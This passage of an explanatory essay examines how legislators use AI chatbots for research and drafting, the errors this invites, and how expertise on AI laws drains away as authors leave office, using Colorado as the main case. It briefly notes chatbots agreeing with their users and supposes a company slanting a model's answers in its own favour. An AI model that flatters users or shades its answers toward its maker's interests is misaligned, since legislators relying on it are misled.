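Priestley asked how other states protect the data they hold on people, particularly from the federal government and companies. The answers drew her attention to California's State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and introduced a Vermont bill based on the California act. McQue's account ends with the bill's introduction. Even with AI, Priestley still turned to an outside group, but she went with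 her own question instead of waiting for a lobbyist to bring her a bill.

Legislators also use AI to write and revise bills. In South Dakota, John Hughes drafted a bill to create a new class of taxable property, and his colleague Kent Roe used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it fit the state's existing property tax system. Hughes, a lawyer who seldom handles property tax, told the House Taxation Committee on February 12, 2026 that he was "astounded" by the result, but the committee rejected the bill that morning.

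Soon afterward, the same committee advanced a different property tax bill, from Scott Odenbach, which would have averaged valuations over several years. Odenbach said he had used "a little AI" on it, "but maybe not enough". When Roe asked whether the bill would work within the existing tax structure, Odenbach said he probably should have put it through an AI "constitutional stress test". Legislators later amended the bill and made it part of a compromise with the governor's office, but the compromise failed in the state senate. The bill with more help from AI did worse in committee, but two bills are too few to tell whether Grok improved the drafting, especially since a committee can reject a well-drafted bill because it opposes the tax.

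### Using AI in hearings

Priestley says state legislators and lobbyists use AI to transcribe hearings on YouTube, which lets them follow hundreds of bills across committees that meet at the same time. A new member could search those transcripts for every objection witnesses raised to a definition. This would recover some institutional memory, but only of objections voiced in public.

One U.S. House appropriations subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write members' questions. Checking a lobbyist's claims during testimony would be a natural next step. Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, thinks chatbots could be useful for quick research on the chamber floor. But the reporting from Kansas, South Dakota, Vermont and Congress includes no case of a legislator using AI to catch a false claim during testimony.

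Engine has claimed that startups could not keep the training data records that California's AB 412 would require. To check this claim, a member could ask an AI system how developers collect and log their data, which parts of the bill would be hardest to meet, and what question would show whether compliance is impossible or just expensive. She would do best to use the answer to write a question for the witness, who can correct the system's errors on the record, whereas a mistaken fact in her own speech may go unchallenged.

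### Whether AI makes legislators less dependent on lobbyists

AI can give any member some of the help that lobbyists give their allies, namely research and drafting, on any subject and at almost no cost. It doesn't need to be very good to compete with a lobbyist's advice. In the earlier example of a testing rule, advice from a lobbyist with a known bias of 0.1 left a newcomer with an expected squared error of 0.031. If unbiased answers from an AI system let her place the right rule within a range of width w, her expected squared error would be w²/12. That is below 0.031 when w is less than about 0.61, so an answer that ruled out only about two-fifths of the scale would be as useful as the lobbyist's.

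Lobbyists can use the same systems, though. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, says AI is making overworked congressional staff busier because lobbyists and constituents also use it to write to them. Priestley reports a worry among Vermont's policy staff that a lobbyist could hand a committee chair an AI-drafted amendment that passes without a lawyer reading it, though she knows of no case so far. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects a similar problem in agencies, where large numbers of AI-written comments on a proposed rule could bury comments from the people the rule would affect.

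Members with the least help therefore gain the most from easier research, but they are also the least able to handle the extra mail and amendments. Lobbyists also keep an advantage in political intelligence. A chatbot can list the usual arguments against a bill, but a lobbyist who spent the morning in the capitol may know which senators have just changed their minds.

### Overseeing agencies

AI could also help legislators check what agencies do. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that government needs expert agencies to handle complex technology, but that their expertise makes their decisions hard for legislators, courts and the public to follow. A recent federal revision of the fine-particle pollution standard changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Few members of Congress could read all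 that, but AI could help them find the assumptions behind the number and test whether the evidence supports them.

Caputo thinks current systems could do much of this if they drew their answers from the agency's own record, although each use would need testing. Federal agencies are also adopting AI and reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory. Caputo would require an agency to document the purpose, testing and versions of each system it relies on, and to go through a new procedure when an update effectively changes a rule. People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that the House adopted AI so quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch.

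In the testing example, better information changes how much a legislator should delegate. A newcomer in a chamber that does not watch the agency delegates when her disagreement with the agency is smaller than 0.29. If AI narrowed the right answer to a range of 0.4, that limit would fall to 0.12, because she could write a decent rule herself. If AI also helped her chamber prevent half of the agency's drift, the limit would rise to 0.23, so she might delegate about as much as before but with far better control over the result.

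No legislature has yet shown that Caputo's proposal works. Making reading easier also gives members no new reason to do work that voters seldom reward. An agency's record contains only what somebody wrote down, whereas the inquiry into California's insurance commissioner began with a phone call.

### Errors a newcomer cannot spot

In February 2026, Novstrup spoke in the South Dakota House in favor of a bill to make ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine easier to get. Some people promote the two drugs for COVID-19, but federal regulators have not approved either for that use. Novstrup told the House that he was "not qualified to know the answer" and then read parts of a Gemini summary aloud. He also warned that people should always be skeptical of such summaries, but a listener with no medical training had no way to act on the warning.

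John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative matter and got a citation to a state law that does not exist. When he objected, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, where it doesn't exist either. Hoheisel has also received false information, especially about case law. Neither account names the model, and models have improved greatly since Hoheisel started using ChatGPT in 2023, so these errors are weak evidence of how often the best current systems fail. But many offices do not use the best systems. U.S. Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over AI safety, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

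Roe's safeguard is to ask the same question ten times and trust the answer if nine of the ten are similar. This guards against random errors but not against an error that recurs on every run, such as relying on a law the state has since amended. Suppose 5% of questions produce the same wrong answer on every run. For the other questions, each run is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong answers match. The share of wrong answers is then as follows.

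| Chance that a run avoids a random error (p) | Wrong if the legislator asks once | Wrong when at least nine of ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 12% |
| 98% | 7% | 5% |

Repetition halves the error rate of the unreliable model but does little for the reliable one, because most of its remaining mistakes are consistent. As models improve, Roe will learn less from his test and will have to check the law itself. Idaho's legislative staff office likewise teaches its analysts to check the output themselves. In its April 2026 guidance, the office takes them through a budget summary, prompt by prompt, then instructs them to leave ChatGPT and check every figure and statement by hand.

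South Dakota's council reviews every bill before it goes on the session's list, so a lawyer has a chance to catch an invented citation, but nobody reviews speeches. Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator, told Hult that standards of rigor had fallen in the past year and that colleagues were no longer ashamed to say they had just looked something up.

The way legislators question a chatbot can also mislead them. Priestley notes that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that a legislator is often looking for support for a bill she has already decided to pass. The legislator could instead ask for the best case against the bill, which a lobbyist on her side has little reason to give her.

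### Confidentiality and the rules chambers have adopted

Prompts to an AI system can reveal a legislator's plans. In North Dakota, staff lawyers keep bill drafts confidential, but a member who pastes a draft into a free chatbot gives it to a company outside that arrangement. Washington's legislature is rewriting its AI policy and trying to decide whether staff prompts are public records. If they are, a bill's opponent could request them to see which weaknesses the sponsor had worried about.

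Idaho's guidance tells staff not to use AI for a task if they cannot remove confidential information from the prompt. The US House bars staff from entering sensitive material, such as constituents' details, and from using AI to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalize legislation, though AI may help draft a bill. The Senate instead approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use with Senate data and gave employees free licenses, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. These licenses keep more work in systems the Senate has vetted, but they do not stop people from using their own accounts. One Republican aide put years of text messages and contacts into a personal Claude account.

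Enforcement is weak. Most congressional staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody it asked could name a staff member either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Staff get little training in using the tools safely, according to AEI's *Can Congress Use AI?*, because the technology offices want members to decide what their own staff may do. Senator Elissa Slotkin requires training, forbids her staff to use AI for final products such as speeches, and makes unannounced checks.

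State legislatures have even fewer rules on AI use. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that the share of legislative offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20% to 23.5% between 2024 and 2025, while staff use of AI more than doubled. Kansas has no AI rules for legislators, and South Dakota's research council has no formal AI policy.

Without disclosure rules, members may not know that AI drafted the text they are voting on. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, drafted ordinances with a free ChatGPT account and did not tell the council before it voted. The council passed one anti-discrimination policy four days after he generated it, with only the contact details changed. The manager said that a person reviews every ordinance, but some of his ChatGPT sessions lasted three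 minutes or less. In Missouri, metadata in a file of legislators' proposed AI rules listed OpenAI as the author, though the chairman had denied that anyone used a language model, according to a report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me AI Writing For Missouri Politicos* (2026). Metadata can show which software produced a file, but not how much of the text a person wrote or changed.

### Relying on companies that the legislature regulates

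The companies that sell these systems also lobby on AI bills. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to word chatbot rules to exempt some of their own products. OpenAI has helped train senior congressional staff through a nonprofit, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?* A company could also adjust a model to give answers that suit the company, which Priestley considers a serious risk. When she asked a model about the harms of AI, she was surprised that it gave her evidence of them.

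An AI system that answers one question candidly may still slant its answer to a narrower one, such as where to set a computing threshold. In the testing example, suppose an AI system narrows the right answer to a range of 0.4 but shifts that range by 0.2 in the company's favor, and the legislator doesn't notice. Her expected squared error is 0.4²/12 + 0.2², or 0.053, worse than the 0.031 she would get from the lobbyist whose bias she knew. Comparing models from rival companies should expose a slant peculiar to one of them, but not one they all shared, perhaps against strict rules for developers in general.

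Legislatures could also run their own systems. The Library of Congress has asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would serve the Congressional Research Service among others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would give Congress more control over the sources and instructions behind an answer, though Congress might still have to get the underlying model from a company.

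Legislators can learn something about AI by using the companies' products. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants much stricter regulation, filmed himself questioning Claude about data privacy and data centers. He told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026), that legislators need "a sense of what the technology is about". A few conversations would help a member see which products a definition of "chatbot" covers, but would teach her little about how a developer tests a model before release.

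### What AI does not supply

AI is best at supplying subject knowledge on request, and it can also explain written procedure, such as how a bill moves through committee. It helps much less with knowledge nobody has recorded. A new member of the Colorado legislature could ask AI why her state replaced its 2024 AI law and get a good account of the public arguments, but not of what the sponsors conceded in private or whether they would concede it again.

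With better records, AI systems can retrieve information that once depended on a staff member's memory. Representative Julie Fedorchak's staff used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of bills she had worked on and material from constituents and outside groups. The aide who uploaded his messages can now ask Claude which reporters he has approached about a subject and how each exchange went. But he keeps that record in a personal account, so his office could lose it when he leaves.

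When experienced legislators leave, their relationships are harder to replace than their knowledge. A newcomer might use AI to learn how a colleague has voted, but it cannot give the colleague a reason to trust her. One reason to leave policy judgment to legislators is that voters elected them to choose between people's interests and can remove them for choosing badly. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that language models lack policy judgment because they only predict which words should come next. That argument is weaker, since a model that works by predicting words can still produce good analysis.

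### California's proposed limit on AI in lawmaking

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, worried that legislators would come to depend on AI to write laws. She planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because she wanted voters to discuss what role AI should have.

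Krell's amendment would still let legislators use AI for research and to compile, compare and summarize laws. It would also allow some use of AI in drafting, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. She did not explain who would determine whether that had happened, or how.

Calo objects that such a rule must specify precisely what it forbids and to whom. Hughes's property tax bill would be a hard case, because a legislator chose the policy and Grok reworked the text to fit the tax code. Because of the penalty, a company that disliked an AI safety law might also challenge it by arguing that a chatbot had made the important choices, and legislators who feared such lawsuits would have a reason to hide their use of AI.

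Legislators already adopt text from lobbyists with few changes, and Krell's amendment is not aimed at that practice. Coglianese says AI could reduce human error and prejudice in lawmaking, but he also fears that legislators who rely on it too much will stop thinking problems through. Calo warns that some may never learn to write laws. The amendment would do little about either danger, since a member could approve every line of an AI draft and still learn nothing. Term limits make this harder to avoid, because drafting takes several sessions to learn and a member with only eight or twelve years to serve has less time to benefit from the skill.

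## Overseeing an AI law after its authors have left

After a legislature passes an AI law, its members still have to judge whether companies comply, whether the definitions fit newer products, and whether the agency in charge is doing its job. The law's authors are the obvious people to ask, but they may leave the legislature before the law takes effect. How much expertise the legislature loses when they leave depends partly on how quickly their knowledge would have gone out of date.

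### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose each member learns g units of something useful in every two-year term. At the end of the term, a share d of everyone's knowledge goes out of date, and newcomers who know nothing take a share q of the seats. If K is the members' average knowledge at the end of a term, the chamber carries (1 − q)(1 − d)K into the next term and adds g. In the long run, K settles at

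K = g / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

The table's unit of knowledge is what a legislator learns in one term, so g is 1. It compares the two shares of newcomers from the earlier worked example, 20% without a term limit and 34% with an eight-year limit.

| Knowledge that goes out of date each term | Average knowledge with 20% newcomers | With 34% newcomers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.17 | 2.68 | 36% |
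| 20% | 2.78 | 2.12 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.49 | 10% |

Knowledge of how developers test their most advanced models probably belongs near the bottom of the table. Procedural knowledge and institutional memory belong near the top, because a member who knows how to save a bill in committee, or why an earlier one failed, can use that for many years.

Turnover does little harm in the bottom row because veterans don't know much more than anyone else. If half of what members know goes out of date each term, even a member who never left would have at most two terms' worth of current knowledge. Continued learning matters more because average knowledge is proportional to g. If members learned 10% less each term, the chamber would lose about as much knowledge as it does from the extra turnover.

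The formula understates the effect of a term limit because it assumes that departing members know only as much as the average member, whereas a limit removes the longest-serving members. If we follow each class of members separately through the earlier example, knowledge falls by 49% instead of 36% in the top row and by 13% instead of 10% in the bottom row, so the contrast between the two kinds of knowledge remains.

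### Newcomers with technical careers

Some new legislators know a lot about AI. Alex Bores had a master's degree in computer science and had worked for the data company Palantir before he entered the New York Assembly in 2023. In 2025, in his second term, he led the RAISE Act to passage.

Suppose newcomers bring an average of k units of current knowledge with them. Average knowledge then settles at

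K = (g + qk) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

More turnover raises this average when k exceeds g(1 − d)/d. If half of members' knowledge goes out of date each term, turnover helps when newcomers bring more than one term's worth of learning on the job. If only 5% goes out of date, they need more than 19 terms' worth, or 38 years. Turnover could therefore improve a chamber's grasp of the technology while damaging its knowledge of procedure and past bargains.

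One specialist can raise the average a lot. If nine newcomers know nothing about AI and the tenth is an engineer with ten terms' worth of knowledge, k is 1. The average also understates her value if colleagues trust her enough to ask for help. But her knowledge goes out of date too, and at 50% a term, only about 6% of what she brought would still be current after eight years, so she would have to keep learning.

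Term limits open more seats but do not by themselves bring in more engineers. In the 2002 national survey, new legislators had similar occupations in states with and without term limits.

### Colorado's law from 2024 to 2026

The prime sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI Act were Robert Rodriguez, who led the work in the Senate, and Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel in the House. Rodriguez and Titone had served since January 2019, but Rutinel was a newcomer. He had joined the House by appointment in October 2023, about seven months before Governor Jared Polis signed the bill.

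Polis signed Colorado's AI law reluctantly. Technology companies said it would drive AI developers out of the state, and objected particularly to the detailed disclosures it required about the risk of discrimination and to its process for appealing AI decisions. The Sum and Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* recounts the later attempts to change the law. Rodriguez ran a task force to repair it before the 2025 session, then abandoned his own bill because few participants supported it. Two rival bills failed in a special session later that year. Legislators could not agree on liability, so they only moved the law's start date from February to the end of June 2026.

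In October 2025, Polis appointed a working group of business, education and consumer advocates, which met in private. It announced a unanimous plan in March 2026, though Titone told The Colorado Sun (2026) that many members had attached caveats to their yes votes. Rodriguez, the original law's main author, said he looked forward to reading the recommendations, which suggests that he had not followed the group's wording closely.

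Rodriguez and the Senate president, James Coleman, introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The House received it on May 7 and passed it two days later, 57 to 6. The Senate gave final approval on May 12, 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Senate's business and technology committee heard 23 witnesses in about 75 minutes. Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted amendments, and the working group's facilitator was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had served on the working group and praised its plan, but she too asked for amendments.

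At each stage, more of the detailed knowledge seems to have moved outside the legislature. In 2024 the sponsors knew the text best. By 2026 the members of the governor's group, many of whom represented organizations that lobby the legislature, probably knew the most about the compromise. Turnover did not cause this shift, because all three original sponsors were still in office. They had experience and knew the subject, but they could not get the two sides to agree. In *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez told CBS News that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time.

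The replacement covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Developers must tell deployers, the organizations that use a system, what it is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. Deployers must tell people that they are using the system. After an unfavorable decision, a deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review of the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

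Many of the disputes behind these provisions were more about law and politics than technology. The special-session bill failed over a proposal that would have let a person recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. The new law divides fault between them according to how much each contributed. Knowing why the sides accepted that division will be useful for as long as the clause exists. In the model, turnover damages this kind of knowledge most.

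### Who is leaving Colorado's legislature

Colorado legislators may serve eight consecutive years in each chamber. The table combines news of the 2026 elections with two lists from the Colorado General Assembly, *Term Limit Information for Members of the Colorado State Senate* (2026) and *Term Limit Information for Members of the Colorado House of Representatives*.

| Prime sponsor | Law | Year of term limit | What happened in 2026 |
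|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Rodriguez, senator | 2024 and 2026 | 2026 | Reached the limit |
| Brianna Titone, representative | 2024 | 2026 | Reached the limit |
| Manny Rutinel, representative | 2024 | 2030 | Won a seat in the US House |
| Monica Duran, representative | 2026 | 2026 | Reached the limit and ran for the state senate |
| James Coleman, senator | 2026 | 2028 | Was not up for election |
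| Jennifer Bacon, representative | 2026 | 2028 | House Democrats chose her as the next speaker |

When the new legislature meets in January 2027, none of the 2024 law's three original sponsors will be in the chamber where they passed it. Term limits removed two of them, although Rodriguez's limit applied only to the Senate and he could have run for the House in 2026. Rutinel could have stayed for four more years, but he defeated a Republican incumbent for a seat in Congress, as the Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026) reports.

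Term limits account for slightly less than half of the departures planned as of June 2026. Colorado Politics' *Colorado legislature braces for high turnover* (2026) lists 15 representatives and six senators who were leaving their seats. Term limits forced out seven of the representatives and three of the senators. The article counts a fourth senator, Lisa Cutter, as term-limited, but the official list puts her limit in 2030. She ran for county commissioner. The other ten retired or ran for another office. These counts exclude members who lost in November.

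Of the 45 legislators who sponsored or co-sponsored the 2026 law, only eight were leaving, four of them because of term limits. Many of the law's supporters therefore remain, but adding one's name to a popular bill takes little knowledge of it. The legislators who led its passage are much harder to replace. Besides Rodriguez and Duran, the majority leaders of the two chambers, the legislature is losing the House speaker, Julie McCluskie, to term limits.

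The executive branch is changing at the same time. Polis reached his term limit, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office writes the rules for the AI law, won the election to succeed him (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold is set to become attorney general (KOAA News 5, 2026, *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado's next Attorney General*). Weiser, who supervised the rules, will therefore decide whether to sign any bill that changes the law, while his successor enforces it. Career lawyers in the attorney general's office may be the best source of continuity.

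An informal promise may not outlast this change. Weiser's office told businesses in October 2026 that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to the law. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement "does not bind future enforcement decisions" (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It asked for a compliance period of at least twelve months or, failing that, for the office to write the policy into the rules. The Chamber wants lighter enforcement, but it is right that Griswold could take a stricter view.

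The new legislature will also have more power to reopen the compromise. *Democrats capture supermajorities — and then some — in Colorado Legislature* (Sealover, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities large enough to override a governor's veto. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, could also force legislators to return to the subject. The suit was pending when Polis signed the replacement and could delay the start date, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

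### Authors in California, New York and Texas

The best-known legislators who wrote AI laws in three other large states also ran for Congress or decided to retire. Scott Wiener led California's frontier AI law, SB 53, through the state senate, according to California Insider's *California Lawmakers Wrap Up Session With Surge of Bills*. He entered a US House race in 2025, although California's term limit would have let him stay in the senate until 2028.

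New York has no term limits, but Bores also ran for Congress. The state elects its whole Assembly every two years, so a member who runs for the US House normally gives up the Assembly seat, win or lose. New York is also losing legislators with much longer careers, including Michael Gianaris, the deputy majority leader of the state senate, who is retiring after more than 25 years in the legislature, according to City & State New York (2026). Texas has no term limits either, but Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote its 2025 AI law, announced that year that he would not seek another term.

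Six legislators wrote these laws in Colorado, California, New York and Texas. Term limits barred two from running again, three ran for Congress and one chose to retire. Six people are too few to show what usually happens, and these six are among the most prominent state legislators working on AI, which makes it easier for them to run for higher office. Still, their cases show that abolishing term limits would not guarantee that a law's authors stay to oversee it.

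Term limits may also encourage some of these moves, as they encourage representatives to run for the state senate before they reach the limit. That explanation is less likely for Rutinel, whose limit was four years away.

A move to Congress can also preserve knowledge. Rutinel can use what he learned in Colorado when Congress considers whether a federal standard should override state AI laws. But he will no longer be in the state legislature to question the attorney general about how Colorado's law is working.

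### Review clauses

A law can require a report or review on a fixed date so that oversight doesn't depend on someone remembering to ask. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and completed under the AI law. The attorney general must also report how often the office gave companies a chance to correct a violation, how often they failed to do so, and how often no correction was possible.

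But the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* ends the duty to report on January 1, 2030, so the legislature will receive only two of these reports, in January 2028 and January 2029. Coleman and Bacon should still be in office for the first, but both reach their term limits in 2028. When the second arrives, probably none of the law's prime sponsors will hold the seat they held in 2026.

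The report's contents also limit its value. If the attorney general brings no cases, a new member will not be able to tell from the report whether companies are obeying the law or the office is failing to enforce it. The number of complaints would help, but the law does not require the report to include it. Members can still ask for that number at the hearing, if they know to.

This matters because only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure rules and consumer rights. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for this in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. The law takes effect halfway through that budget year, so the figure does not measure the eventual cost of enforcement. But it is a reason to ask, when the first report arrives, how much investigating the office's staff could do.

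The review clause in California's SB 53 is better suited to a changing technology because it directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, starting in 2027. The department will have to consider regularly whether the threshold of 10^26 computing operations still picks out the most capable models. If it doesn't, legislators who arrived after 2025 can see that without knowing why Wiener chose the number. The legislature still has to act on the recommendations, and a department that lacks specialists may repeat what companies tell it.

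On the day Colorado replaced its AI law, Polis also signed a more general safeguard, a bill that requires state agencies to review their rules every five years, CBS News reports. If the requirement covers the attorney general's AI rules, the first review could come as late as the end of 2031. That may be soon enough for a rule about how to word a notice, but it is a long time to wait before checking a definition of the technology.

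### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This gives them a stronger reason to act than a report does. It also means that if they cannot agree, the provisions lapse instead of staying in force.

Colorado's experience suggests that a deadline can put a difficult subject on legislators' agenda but doesn't give them the knowledge or agreement they need to settle it. The AI law's approaching start date brought them back to it in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2025, they only postponed the date. In 2026, they replaced the law, but they had a unanimous plan from the working group to start from.

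If the 2024 law had been in force and due to expire in 2025, the same deadlock would have ended it. A sunset clause on a whole law therefore favors its opponents, who only have to prevent agreement on renewing it. Turnover adds to this advantage when the members who would have defended the law have left but the companies' lobbyists remain.

Until 2030, Colorado's 2026 law usually requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if a correction is possible. The working group had proposed 90 days. This concession to business expires on the same date as the duty to report, so enforcement becomes stricter if legislators do nothing.

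Companies that want to keep the 60 days will probably ask for an extension by the 2029 session, the last regular one before the deadline. The two reports should show how often companies used the time to comply. But most of the people still involved who remember what business gave up for the concession may be lobbyists. A new member would be wise to ask the consumer groups that took part for their account of that trade.

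Legislators could instead have let the concession expire and kept the reports. Members in 2031 will need to know how the attorney general enforces the law at least as much as members in 2028 will, and fewer of them will remember what its authors intended. Companies and developers have to keep records for only three years, so evidence about decisions made in early 2027 may also start to disappear in 2030.

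### Committees and written handovers

A standing committee, such as the New York Senate technology committee that Kristen Gonzalez chairs, outlasts its members and can call an agency back year after year. A temporary task force is less useful for oversight because its work normally ends with a report. Kentucky's AI task force delivered its recommendations in late 2025, so legislators will need another body to check whether agencies carried them out.

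A committee can lose its knowledge of a law when its members leave. In Colorado, two of the five senators who heard the testimony on the 2026 law are leaving, one because of term limits and one by choice. California's Assembly Judiciary Committee remained in place under term limits, but it stopped a much smaller share of bills under a new chair. To oversee an AI law, a committee needs some members who stay on it, staff who worked on earlier bills, and a regular date for questioning the agency.

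Written records can help if they include reasons. The official summary of Colorado's hearing lists every witness and their position. It also records that Rodriguez "explained the purpose" of two amendments, but not what the purpose was. The amendments are attached, so a new member can see what they changed. To learn why, she would have to find a recording or ask someone who was there.

The Colorado General Assembly also publishes a summary of each year's technology bills, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 edition covers bills that failed as well as those that passed, including three that would have restricted police access to data that could identify people. A new legislator planning a similar bill can at least find out that colleagues have tried before.

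A departing author could leave a short handover note listing, for each important definition, the problem the wording was meant to solve, the alternatives the sponsors rejected, and the evidence that should make a later legislature reconsider it. For a computing threshold, that evidence might be a new model that falls below the line but can do what the sponsors feared. Describing such evidence would be especially useful for AI, because the author can record what to watch for even if nobody can predict when it will happen.

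Authors have reasons to leave things out of notes on their own law, though. A sponsor may not want to admit that a clause was a poor compromise, and a company challenging the law in court could use the admission. Nonpartisan staff could write a more balanced note and ask opponents to add their objections, but staff often have to keep what members told them confidential. There is no good evidence yet on whether such notes improve oversight, and they can help only if later members read them.

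Successors can learn more if they work on the law before its authors leave. Two prime sponsors of Colorado's 2026 law, one in each chamber, reached term limits that year. The other two, Coleman and Bacon, can stay until 2028, which gives them two years to involve members who can serve longer. Bacon will be speaker for that time, so she can influence who those members are and which committees they join, but she will also have to run the rest of the House's business.
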